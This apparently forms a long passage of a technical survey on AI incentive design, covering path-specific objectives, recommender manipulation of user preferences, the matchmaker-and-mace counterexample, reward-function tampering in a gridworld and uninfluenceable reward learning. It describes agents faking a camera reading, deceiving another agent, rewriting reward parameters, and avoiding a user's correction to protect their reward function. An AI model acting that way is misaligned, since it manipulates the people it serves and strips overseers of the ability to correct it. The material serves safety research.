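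The rule can also have several solutions, some of them bad. In the diamond example, let B be the camera's setting. If the copy guards, the camera is accurate and the best reply is to guard, for a score of 0.7. But if the copy always fakes, the camera shows a diamond whatever the agent does. Guarding then only lowers the score, and idling scores the same as faking, so always faking is also a solution. The agent has no incentive to fake the reading, but if it expects to do so, it has no reason to stop. If faking lowered the score even slightly, idling would be the better reply and this solution would disappear.

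### Evidence the agent throws away

Another problem is that the copy cuts the agent off from evidence about B as well as from influence over it. Suppose the agent sees a coin flip before making either a paperclip or a staple. Someone then presses a button if the coin landed heads. The agent gets 3 for a paperclip if the button is pressed, 2 for a staple if it is not, and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Score under the rule | Real average |
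|---|---|---|
| Always make a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always make a staple | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paperclip on heads, staple on tails | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Staple on heads, paperclip on tails | 1.25 | 0 |

The agent cannot affect the button, so it should follow the coin. But when it applies the rule to whole policies, the copy's button depends on the copy's coin. The agent's own coin then carries no information about the button, and the best policy scores the same as the worst. For the same reason, an agent that ignored its effect on its off switch might see people reaching for the switch and do nothing to leave its work in a safe state.

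Pearl's nested potential responses avoid this fault because they change the action and keep the noise the same. If the coin landed heads, the button's baseline value is "pressed", and the agent makes a paperclip. The fault therefore comes from drawing B separately, which an objective doesn't need to do to ignore a channel.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes a simpler change, drawing B from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the agent's plans. This removes the need to find a fixed point. But commenters on the post point out that the distribution may not match the agent's real situation. If it comes from random behaviour, and people never press the button on an AI that acts at random, the agent will be sure that nobody will press it and won't look. An agent that can modify itself may also want to lock in its current estimate of B, because it calculates that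 B doesn't depend on its actions.

A later reply describes an agent that buys a lottery ticket and arranges for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. If the button stays unpressed, the ticket has won. The calculation holds the probability of an unpressed button fixed, so the agent counts on winning in all those cases. This trick works only if the calculation conditions on B, treating the button's state as evidence about the ticket. Olah and Taylor's formula sets B with do(B), which provides no evidence about the ticket. Armstrong's quantum measurement also blocks the trick, because the agent cannot rig the result.

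### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues built their method on Pearl's path-specific effects and also asked which parts of the world call for such treatment. They call a state delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They give five reasons why a state may be subtle:

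- There may be no ethical ranking of its possible values, or it may be wrong to write one into a machine, as with users' political views.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may not be able to describe it reliably.
- The reward may be clear but unenforceable. If the state is the code that computes the reward, an agent that alters the code may also remove the penalty for altering it.
- The law may forbid rewarding it. An agent paid for moving the market price of an asset could be guilty of market manipulation.
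- The designers may prefer to keep roles separate, for example because a second agent uses the state to measure the first one's performance. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to asking judges to apply the law whatever the political consequences.

Leaving a delicate state out of the reward function does not protect it. Suppose a recommender earns one point per click. Its reward function doesn't mention users' beliefs, but those beliefs affect what users click on, so the recommender can still earn more points by changing them.

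### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues divide the world at each time step t into a delicate state Z and everything else, which they call the robust state S. In general, each of these can depend on both of their previous values and on the agent's previous action A. The path-specific objective for an action a is its effect on total reward, compared with a default action ā, along every path that does not enter Z. Apart from a constant, which makes no difference to the agent's choice, this equals

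U(take a now, follow π afterwards, with Z set to Z_ā),

where U is total reward, π is the policy the agent expects to follow later, and Z_ā is the series of values that Z would have taken after the default action, with the same noise.

The proof that this removes the incentive to control Z has three steps:

1. Delete every arrow into Z from the agent's current and later actions, and every arrow into Z from the robust state over the same period. Deleting only the arrows from the actions would leave the indirect path A → S → Z.
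2. An agent that does best by the path-specific objective in the real environment also does best by ordinary reward in this modified model. Its incentives are therefore the ones that the modified graph shows.
3. In that graph, no directed path leads from the action to Z, so the test for instrumental control incentives rules one out.

Carey's thesis explicitly connects instrumental control incentives to Pearl's natural indirect effects. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on Z when its decision has a natural indirect effect on its utility through Z. The path-specific objective leaves this effect out.

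In the smeared-lens example, this means cutting D → C as well as A → C, so the owner needs a simulator to calculate the score.

The arrows out of Z remain, so the agent can still observe the delicate state and take it into account. It also still benefits if Z happens to take a favourable value, as the diamond robot would from a night with no thief. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes such benefits from what an agent gains by influencing a variable through its own decision. The path-specific objective removes only the second kind of gain.

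### A person in the way

Farquhar and colleagues show the consequences with a small game. An agent gets more reward for reaching an ice-cream cone before the ice cream melts. If it takes the long path, the ice cream melts before it arrives and the reward is small. The short path is fast enough, but a person is standing on it beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
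|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, game ends | reward 1, game ends |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, game ends |
| Barge | person falls in, reward 0 | nothing happens |

Farquhar and colleagues also calculate a corrected return, which measures the harm by deducting 11 for pushing the person in. The designers could have put that penalty in the reward function of a game this simple, but the method is intended for states where nobody knows what penalty to write, so the agents never receive the corrected return.

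An ordinary agent barges the person out of its way and takes the short route. The path-specific agent scores its options as if the person's position will not change. Under that assumption, barging would leave the short route blocked, so the agent takes the long one. A third agent uses the path-specific objective but takes a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident.

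| Agent | What it does | Average reward | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | takes the long way, or the short way after an accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The third agent knocks the person in on about 1 run in 20, judging by the difference between its two figures divided by the penalty of 11. When that happens, it deliberately takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues say this is what we want in many cases, since the agent adapts to new circumstances without having sought them. In this game, there seems little wrong with taking the short way after an accident, because taking the long way would not get the person out of the river. An agent that took the long way even after an accident would have a corrected return of roughly 0.5.

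The agent's omissions are more troubling. Suppose it had a fourth action, pulling the person out, with a reward of 0. It would never choose that action on purpose, because it gets no credit for changing the person's position in either direction. It also has no reason to become less clumsy.

The agent has no reason to become clumsier either, since it evaluates every plan as if the person will stay put. But if its developers compared their trained agents by ordinary reward, the clumsy one would win by 1.43 to 1. Repeatedly selecting agents this way could unintentionally favour those that have more accidents, even though none of them is trying to have one.

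Taking advantage of accidents is more dangerous if the delicate state is a sensor. If the wind blows a photograph over the camera watching the diamond, a robot that uses the camera's current setting as its baseline will stop guarding the diamond. The agent in the game should respond to where the person really is, but the robot should keep acting as if the camera worked, so its designers would have to fix the baseline at the camera's intended setting.

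### Choosing the baseline

The game uses the simplest of three baselines that Farquhar and colleagues suggest.

| Baseline | Value given to the delicate state | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | what it would become if the agent followed a policy they trust | a simulation good enough to show how the whole system would develop |
| Assumed drift | a forecast from a rule about how it usually changes | knowledge of how it changes naturally |
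| Frozen state | its value at the start | a record of that value, and reason to expect little change |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the trusted policy the most principled choice and regard the other two as heuristics. The difference would matter in the ice-cream game if the person were about to walk on and the ice cream could survive a short wait. An agent with a frozen baseline would treat the person as a permanent obstacle and take the long way. It would wait and then take the short way if it instead used a rule that people usually move on within a minute, or a simulation of a polite policy that predicted the person would leave.

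Each baseline can be wrong. If the assumed drift is too optimistic, the agent may wait for someone who never moves. If the "trusted" policy itself pushes people, the agent may start down the short route as if someone had already cleared it. But these mistakes don't restore the agent's incentive to push people, because none of the three baselines depends on what the agent does.

If the baseline depends on anything downstream of the action, even indirectly, the incentive to control the delicate state returns. The baseline should also not depend on the policy being trained. If it does, the usual proofs that training will settle on a good policy no longer apply. Olah and Taylor's rule depends on that policy, which is why their agent has to find a fixed point.

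Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier safety proposals amount to choosing a baseline. Proposals that score future states with a frozen copy of the reward function, or of a model of a user's preferences, use a frozen state as the baseline. Counterfactual reward functions use a trusted policy. Decoupled approval uses a separate sample from the agent's own policy, much like Olah and Taylor's copy.

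All three baselines require the designers to observe at least part of the delicate state, which is easier for a position or a piece of code than for somebody's beliefs. If part of the delicate state is hidden from the agent but known to the designers, they can still calculate the objective and train the agent on the result. The designers must also decide how to divide the world into variables and where to draw the boundary between robust and delicate state. An agent with no incentive to control a delicate state may still change it as a side effect, so the method is safe only if the state is stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm.

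### Losing useful influence

The channel an agent could use to manipulate may also be the one it uses to do its job. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested the path-specific objective in two small games where one agent can deceive another. In both games, they cut the arrow from the first agent's action to the second agent's decision.

In the first game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only that choice decides whether to attack. The defender gets 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. Without any safeguard, it learns to defend every time so that the opponent mistakes a weak defender for a strong one, and it earns 2.9 on average. A defender trained with the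 path-specific objective ignores its effect on the opponent and does what suits its type, so it behaves honestly and earns 2.8 on average.

In the second game, an informant sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a report to someone who has to bet on that number. The informant usually earns reward if the bet is right, but one time in ten it would earn more from a particular wrong bet. Its report affects its reward only by influencing the bet. When that path is cut, every report earns the same reward, so the informant learns nothing and has no reason to tell the truth, though it doesn't lie on purpose.

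Sahbane and colleagues compared the path-specific objective with an algorithm they call shielding, which starts with a policy known to be honest and accepts a better one only after checking every possible situation for deception. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. It distinguishes honest reports from false ones. The path-specific objective treats all influence on the other agent alike, so it would also discourage persuading, teaching or coordinating with a person. But shielding requires a safe starting policy and a workable definition of deception, and checking every situation may be impossible in settings larger than these games.

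### Later uses

Medical statisticians use almost the same objective to choose treatments. *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (2026) cites a 2018 study of HIV drugs by Nabi and colleagues, who looked for the treatment that would most improve patients' CD4 counts, a measure of immune health, while holding their adherence at the level it would have had under a reference treatment. The 2026 paper gives a general rule. For a patient with characteristics X, choose the treatment a that maximises

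E[Y(a, M₋₁(a), M₁(a₀)) | X] − E[C(a, M₋₁(a), M₁(a₀), X)].

Y is the health outcome, C is a cost, M₁ is the variable to hold fixed, M₋₁ stands for the other variables that pass on the treatment's effects, and a₀ is the reference treatment. M₁ corresponds to the delicate state and a₀ to the default action. The treatment gets credit for all its effects except those through M₁.

Designers can also apply the idea to reward models, which are neural networks that score another model's responses. These networks may give higher scores for irrelevant features of a response, such as its length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) identifies the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with such a feature, positively or negatively, and then compares responses with those neurons set to the same values. In Pearl's terms, this estimates a controlled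 direct effect. Designers don't need to simulate a baseline, because they can set the neurons directly. However, choosing neurons by correlation is imperfect, because a neuron that tracks length may also carry information about quality, and some of the bias may pass through neurons that weren't chosen.

*MONA* (2025) uses the test for control incentives to analyse a training method in which an action earns only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, but under MONA that incentive does not extend beyond the current step. The designers therefore don't have to decide which parts of the world are delicate, but they depend on the overseer to judge which actions will turn out well.

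*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) returns to Armstrong's off-switch problem, starting from five requirements that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. An agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not prevent the press, should not cause it, should build the same traits into any agents it creates, and should otherwise pursue its goal. The transformation meets all of these except the one about created agents, which an extension addresses. It can be applied to any goal, and it works even if the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself.

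## Influence that remains when the incentive is gone

A path-specific objective removes an agent's reason to influence a delicate state by scoring each action as if that state had kept its baseline value. Calculating that score requires knowing what happens to everything else. In 2021, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued that this is often unclear, and that an agent may still manipulate a variable its objective holds fixed. They were criticising a design that Carey and colleagues had proposed for social media, in which a system chooses posts by predicting clicks from a model of the user's original opinions, so that it should gain nothing by changing them.

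### The matchmaker and the mace

Armstrong and Gorman apply the design to a mobile game. One patented way to sell in-game items is to match a new player against a stronger one who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, attributes the loss to the weapon, and buys it. An AI that picks opponents to maximise purchases therefore has an incentive to distort R, the player's ranking of the weapons. They propose having the AI predict what the player would buy with the ranking they held before the match.

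In the first version of the example, suppose the shop sells a longsword for 10 and a flashy sword that is no better for 30. Losing to either weapon teaches the player that swords are useful, which is a lesson about how to play (K), but losing to the flashy one also distorts the ranking. A player with the original ranking would think the swords equal and buy the cheaper one. Both opponents therefore score 10, and the AI gains nothing by distorting the ranking.

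The second version replaces the flashy sword with a flashy mace. A player who loses to a mace also starts learning to use one, so a single match changes both K and R. Two models of the player's spending now fit the data. Players buy the mace if they rank it higher in Model A, and if they have begun learning to use it in Model B.

| Match | Skills (K) | Ranking (R) | Actual spending | Model A | Model B |
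|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a longsword | sword | equal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Against a mace | mace | mace is better | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Against a mace, original ranking | mace | equal | never observed | 10 | 30 |

The AI needs the last row to score the mace opponent, but no player ever has both mace skills and the original ranking. More matches of the same kind would not help, because the two models give the same probability to everything the AI sees. If Model A is true and the AI has learned Model B, it will push the mace on players as it did before the correction.

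There are also many models in between. Let K and R each be 1 if the match favoured the mace and 0 otherwise, and suppose

spending = 10 + 20 × [wK + (1 − w)R].

Every value of w from 0 to 1 fits the data perfectly, and the mace opponent's corrected score is 10 + 20w. Only w = 0 removes the advantage over the longsword opponent. A learning method that penalises large weights would split the weight about evenly between K and R, because they always change together. The mace opponent's score would then be about 20, which halves the gain from manipulation but leaves a clear preference for it.

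Armstrong and Gorman compare the problem to a partial derivative, which has no meaning until someone specifies which other variables stay constant. The original diagram for the game had no node for K. The arrow from the choice of opponent to the purchase implicitly included the player's skills.

This difficulty is separate from the recanting witness. In this diagram, K and R are separate results of the match, so the right experiment could determine the effect. The company could let some players lose to the mace and then show them figures proving that the weapons are equal. If this restored their ranking and changed nothing else, the company could use their purchases to fill in the last row.

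The first version also relies on the assumption that the opponent affects purchases only through K and R. If the AI's model may also use the opponent's weapon directly, then "lost to the flashy sword" predicts spending as well as the distorted ranking does, and the ambiguity returns.

### Learning from unusual players

With enough players, the missing combination might occasionally turn up. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are, and so keeps the original ranking, but buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then choose everyone's opponents based on what this artist did.

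The problem is how their version of the algorithm estimates the corrected score. It learns how spending depends on the opponent and the player's ranking after the match, then looks up the value for the original ranking. This measures spending among players who happened to keep their ranking, but the score should measure what an ordinary player would have spent if their ranking had not changed. Suppose 10,000 players lose to the mace and 10 of them keep their ranking, including 8 artists who buy it anyway. Those 10 players spend 26 on average, compared with 10 for the longsword, so the AI shows the mace to everybody.

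Armstrong and Gorman conclude that such a system's behaviour might be surprisingly sensible or completely crazy. They also expect function approximators, such as neural networks, to favour the actions that were best before the correction, because those actions coincided with high spending in the data.

### Replies to the counterexample

Tom Everitt, one of the designers, agreed that an agent may still affect a variable as a side effect when it has no control incentive on that variable, especially if the variable and the agent's utility are statistically dependent. Carey and colleagues had already warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if one variable can act as a proxy for another. Everitt said that what they had called a "control incentive" they would now call an "instrumental control incentive", to distinguish it from control as a side effect.

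Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than this, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties. The mace example supports Armstrong's point. One would expect an ordinary side effect to lower spending about as often as raise it, but a matchmaker using Model B picks whichever opponent has been associated with the most profitable distortion.

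Koen Holtman, who had developed similar designs for agents that act many times, thought the diagram was part of the problem. Armstrong and Gorman had drawn no direct arrow from the choice of opponent to the purchase, but an opponent who stole all of a player's possessions would also increase sales, because the player would have to replace them. Holtman added that arrow, and another between knowledge and ranking to make their connection explicit.

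Holtman then held both K and R at their original values. The AI no longer has to predict the behavior of a player with new skills and an old ranking, though it still has to estimate how much a player would buy after a match if they had learned nothing from it. Fixing each variable also removes some of the AI's ability to increase purchases by acceptable means. Holtman remarked that if one kept fixing more variables, choosing opponents at random would be less cumbersome.

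Holtman prefers to say that such designs "suppress" an incentive, since "remove" suggests nothing is left. Even a design that only suppresses the incentive can be useful. In one of Holtman's examples, a recommender suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves as soon as a post fails to interest them. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5 and on a panda post with probability 0.4, but after clicking on one panda post they click on all the rest.

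| Sequence | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if opinions are held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An ordinary recommender shows panda posts, while one that ignores its effect on opinions shows cat posts. But if the second recommender has only panda posts, it will show those and still change the user's opinions.

Holtman also questioned whether a real recommender could know a user's original opinions, since it has to combine clicks from many people who have already seen its recommendations. Carey and colleagues had suggested predicting clicks with a model that treats posts as independent, or training the model on users who had each seen only one post. Holtman thought the independence assumption was false, and that the second method would work but with much less data. Carey later pointed to work by Carroll and colleagues, who infer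 a user's hidden preferences from gradual changes in behaviour, under assumptions about how those preferences develop.

Armstrong's alternative is to base the counterfactual on a random future event, as in the earlier proposal for utility indifference. Nothing the AI can observe or do now carries information about such an event, so no other variable can act as a proxy for it. This approach suits an off switch that a random device can trigger, but it is harder to see how to apply it to a player's ranking of weapons, which already exists and is connected to much of what the player knows.

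### Impact incentives

Carey defines a broader concept, the impact incentive, that includes side effects. It compares the value of a variable W under the agent's policy with its value under a baseline policy π′. Given a measure of distance δ and a threshold c, there is an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(W_π, W_π′)] > c.

The definition requires only that maximizing the agent's utility always brings about the change in W, whether or not the agent benefits from that change.

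| | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|
| When it exists | the agent's utility depends on its influence over W | every optimal policy moves W away from its baseline |
| What the diagram must contain | a path from the decision through W to a utility node | W and a utility node, both downstream of the decision |
| Bob's fire: the insurance payout | yes | yes |
| Bob's fire: the neighbour's car | no | yes |

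Suppose the matchmaker has learned Model A and the baseline is a longsword opponent. With the ranking held fixed, the longsword and mace opponents both score 10, so one optimal policy leaves the ranking alone and there is no impact incentive on it. But if a match against a mace made players spend one extra coin on costumes, every optimal policy would choose the mace opponent and distort the ranking, even though the matchmaker would still have no instrumental incentive to distort it.

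A recommender could face the same situation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the content a user finds most interesting, given their current views, might also be the content that would radicalise them. Even a recommender with a perfect model of the user, and no confusion between K and R, would then show that content because the user already wants to click on it. The path-specific objective would give it no incentive to stop.

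The impact incentive also depends less on how one draws the agent. As with the actor and critic, the instrumental test can miss a Q-learning system's influence on the future state if the diagram uses the system's own estimate of reward as its utility. By Carey's graphical test, the diagram admits an impact incentive on the future state whether the utility is the estimate or the reward itself, because the future state is downstream of the decision either way.

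An impact measure can limit such effects with a penalty that grows as W moves away from its baseline. The penalty gives the agent an instrumental incentive to control W, since it now gains by keeping W near that baseline. Carey therefore recommends a path-specific objective when people should be free to discover new interests and the only worry is deliberate manipulation, and an impact measure when any drift is unwelcome. The second case might arise if political content creators are drawing users towards extremism and the recommender ought to counteract them. But some designers may want to avoid a recommender that actively holds people's opinions in place.

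As a compromise, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, whether or not it does so intentionally. It measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under a baseline policy. If nobody can observe the preferences directly, it compares the choices that people would make in a fixed situation. However, comparing averages can miss large shifts. A recommender that was equally likely to push a user towards either of two opposite extremes might leave the expected preference unchanged.

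### Stability and the recommender experiment

A path-specific objective places no limit on side effects, so Farquhar and colleagues require the delicate state to be stable. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart easily under pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They also borrow the distinction between accidents and attacks from computer security. Making people type "Delete my_repo" before they delete their files protects against accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. Path-specific objectives are for states that are safe from accidents but not from deliberate attack.

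Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a simulated recommender system that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, it samples users according to their loyalty, and a small neural network chooses an article type for each. A click earns a reward of 1 and makes that type of user more loyal. Whether or not they click, users become slightly more interested in the type of article they just saw.

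The networks learn to predict clicks, and every 10 steps copies of the best ones replace the worst. This favours networks whose users have become more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust. They left the simulation unchanged but recalculated the scores that decide which networks get copied, using three baselines:

- the users' initial preferences
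- the preferences that would have developed under random recommendations
- a forecast in which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step

The experiment used 100 random seeds. All three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the version that used random recommendations as its baseline did marginally better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. An earlier method, which moves the networks to new groups of users at every step, slowed the drift at first. But it also made the networks more accurate in the end, and their users' preferences eventually drifted further.

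But preferences still drifted under the path-specific objective, and some drift occurred even when the recommendations were completely random. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a user's interest in ten topics adds up to 1, with 0.19 for a favourite and 0.09 for each of the others. Each recommendation adds 0.003 to the topic shown, and we then rescale the total to 1. After 100 recommendations of the favourite topic, the user's interest in it rises to 0.40. After 100 random recommendations, it falls to about 0.17 on average. Neither recommender is designed to change the user's interests, but the one that correctly predicts the user's favourite changes them more.

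The experiment therefore supports the claim that removing the incentive reduces manipulation, at least in a simulation whose dynamics the designers know. It also shows that these simulated preferences are not stable. Many real recommenders may have the same problem. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that common algorithms assume preferences never change, so any influence they have on users is an unintended side effect. Other systems also have the incentive. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that current training methods often leave open whether to score an action by a person's earlier or later preferences, and that their implicit choices can reward undesirable influence.

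### What would show that a state is stable

One harmful example can prove that a state is unstable, but no finite set of tests can prove it stable. A manipulable state can't be stable under every possible behaviour, since an agent could stumble on the harmful actions by chance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat stability as a matter of degree that has to be measured empirically.

Testing with random actions is a useful first step, because a state that fails, as the simulated preferences did, needs some other protection. Passing is weaker evidence, because trained agents don't act at random. A more demanding test would be to train many agents on the path-specific objective and measure what happens to the delicate state over a long period. If 300 independent runs caused no harm, the rate of harm would probably be below 1% for agents and environments like those tested, but a more capable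 agent might behave differently.

Testers should also check whether actions that score well with the delicate state held fixed tend to move that state in a particular direction. In the mace example, this check would reveal the problem if players with higher corrected scores for the mace opponent also ended up with more distorted rankings. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using path-specific agents to study such side effects, because any systematic influence that remains can't be due to an instrumental incentive.

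They expect stability in systems that designers can isolate, such as the code for a reward function, and perhaps in those that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The second case seems doubtful. People may keep their views when newspapers, friends and parties push them in different directions, but a recommender used by millions could push many of them in the same direction for years.

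Changes to political preferences are also hard to evaluate. Stability means that side effects are unlikely to be bad, but a state may be delicate because nobody can say which changes to it are bad. In the recommender experiment, Farquhar and colleagues could measure how far preferences had moved but not whether users were worse off. By contrast, designers can usually specify which changes to the code that computes a reward they have authorised, and check for any others.

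## Keeping the reward function out of the agent's reach

Designers can check their reward code for unauthorised changes only if they have first said which changes they allow. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues include such a statement in their definition of reward function tampering.

### Which changes count as tampering

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the reward function that the designers have in mind from the implemented one, usually a program on a nearby computer, that produces the agent's reward. If S_t is the state of the world at time t, then

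- the intended reward is R(S_t; Θ*)
- the reward the agent receives is R(S_t; Θ_t).

The parameters Θ* and Θ_t set how much each feature of the world is worth. Θ* never changes, but Θ_t can, either because the user corrects it or because the agent interferes with it.

Designers expect Θ_t to eventually match Θ* if certain conditions hold. These conditions typically include the agent not modifying the program's source code or distorting the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences Θ_t by causing one of these conditions to fail.

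The paper's running example is a gridworld, a simple simulated world made of squares. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and its reward at each step depends on what is in a goal area:

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but the program initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects both reward parameters. Two other squares represent the program, and stepping on one switches the matching parameter between −1 and +1. The designers' conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't visit the parameter squares.

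Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. The reward per step is then:

| In the goal area | Starting function (rocks +1, diamonds −1) | Intended function (rocks −1, diamonds +1) | Both set to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both rocks | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | −1 | 3 |

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent sets both parameters to +1 and gathers everything, because this earns the maximum reward of 3. Under the intended reward function, this outcome gets a lower reward than an empty goal area.

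Whether an agent has tampered depends on the designers' conditions as well as its moves. If the agent stepped once on each parameter square, it would produce exactly the values that the user would have set, but this would count as tampering because the conditions rule out visiting those squares. Walking past the user changes the same parameters legitimately. If the designers had forgotten the condition against walking around the user, an agent that avoided correction forever would not be tampering by this definition.

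### Scoring futures by today's reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber met this problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent evaluate predicted futures with the reward function it has now. At time k, it maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σ R(S_t; Θ_t),

where both sums run over future times t. This is the same repair that Demski described for utility functions. In the gridworld, the agent now judges every future by the first column of the table. Changing the diamond parameter and gathering everything would score 1, while leaving the program alone and gathering the rocks scores 2. The agent can't change Θ_k itself, because its value was already settled when the agent came to choose.

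If someone changes the program today, the agent will use a different reward function tomorrow. It may then undo its own work, for example by pushing out the rocks it pushed in. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI) and describe two ways an agent can deal with it.

A TI-considering agent takes later changes to its reward function into account. If it passes the user, it will gather the diamond, which is worth −1 by its current function. If it walks around the user, it will gather the rocks, which are worth 2. It therefore avoids both the user and the parameter squares, and gathers rocks. It has an incentive to protect its reward function because doing so lets it control its own later actions, along the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

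A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would go on choosing by its current reward function, whatever happens to the program. It therefore predicts that it will end up with two rocks and a score of 2 whether or not it passes the user, so it has no reason to avoid correction. In the gridworld, it passes the user, who corrects the function, and it then gathers diamonds as intended. But it has no reason to seek correction either, so it would have gathered rocks if the user had been standing in a far corner.

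The choice between TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents depends on what the designers fear most. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidents, such as a software fault, but also preserves any mistakes the designers made in it. A TI-ignoring agent lets the user fix those mistakes but plans badly around changes it could have foreseen. The learning algorithm may determine which kind of agent results, even if nobody chooses it deliberately. Everitt and colleagues cite evidence that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent takes, may be naturally TI-considering. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action at each later step, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

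### Three assumptions about the reward function

These results depend on arrows that the causal diagrams leave out. Everitt and colleagues state the omissions as three assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | Other agents can read the code, so the agent rewrites it to convince them that it will cooperate |
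| Uninformative | The reward function gives no extra information about how the world will develop | The user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, so the agent makes the change to see the reaction |
| State-based | The reward for a given moment depends on the state of the world then, not on which reward function is in place | The function also pays a point for each day without a correction, so the agent prevents corrections |

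The TI-considering agent needs all three assumptions. Without them, it may have reasons to alter its reward function as well as to preserve it. The TI-ignoring agent needs only the first and the third, because it plans as if it will never see later versions of the function and therefore can't expect to learn from them.

Everitt and colleagues accept that these assumptions will not fully hold in many real settings. The privacy assumption looks especially doubtful for a commercial AI system, because its developer, its customers and other AI systems may respond to what they know about its training.

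### Learning a reward that the agent cannot influence

Neither agent does what a sensible assistant would do, which is to expect correction and plan for it without trying to affect its content. For that, the reward function has to depend on something beyond the agent's influence. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the idea with three instructions to a new agent:

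- Maximise the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximise the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour's time.
- Maximise the reward that someone would have written in an hour's time if we had not turned you on.

Under the second instruction, the agent can write its own message. Under the other two, it gains nothing by doing so, because its message would not change what the instruction refers to. Everitt and colleagues analyse two designs that correspond roughly to the first and third instructions.

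Direct learning treats the intended parameters Θ* as hidden and whatever the user says or does as evidence about them. The agent scores each possible future by its expected intended reward, given all the evidence the agent would have by then. In the gridworld, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It would not revise its estimate based on information from a source it knew to be unreliable.

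This makes the agent's model of the user critical. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the designers want rocks, and the user says "diamonds". If the agent assumes the user is right 95% of the time, its probability for diamonds rises from 10% to 68%. If it assumes the user is right only 60% of the time, the probability rises to 14%, and the agent keeps gathering rocks. In this setup, the agent never observes Θ*, so it can't learn from experience how reliable the user is, and the designers have to specify it. They might assume that users pursue their goals more or less rationally, but that assumption doesn't hold for a user whom the agent has deceived or coerced.

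The counterfactual design uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In terms of path-specific effects, that policy is the baseline. If the safe policy in the gridworld is to walk to the user and stay there, the agent predicts that the user would have corrected the program, so it gathers diamonds. The designers don't have to specify how reliable the user is. But the agent must be able to learn how people update the reward function, and that process must work the same way in the real world and the imagined one.

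A counterfactual agent may also ignore a correction it needs. Suppose the user sees the agent scratching the floor with its rocks and adds a penalty for scratches. Under the safe policy, the agent would have stood still and scratched nothing, so the user would never have added the penalty. The agent therefore optimizes a reward function that doesn't include it.

Under assumptions like those in the table, neither design gives the agent a reason to push the reward function in a particular direction, but both give it a reason to seek information. The agent might do this by asking the user a question, which is welcome, but it might also interrogate the user by force. The TI-ignoring agent has no such incentive. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining the approaches, so that the agent learns about its reward but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning went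 wrong, the user could switch the learning off and leave the current reward function in place, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues give these ideas exact definitions. A learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions R once the agent has a complete history of actions and observations. It is uninfluenceable if those probabilities have the form

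P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history),

where the sum runs over the environments μ that the agent might be in. The history tells the agent which environment it is probably in, but the environment alone determines the reward function.

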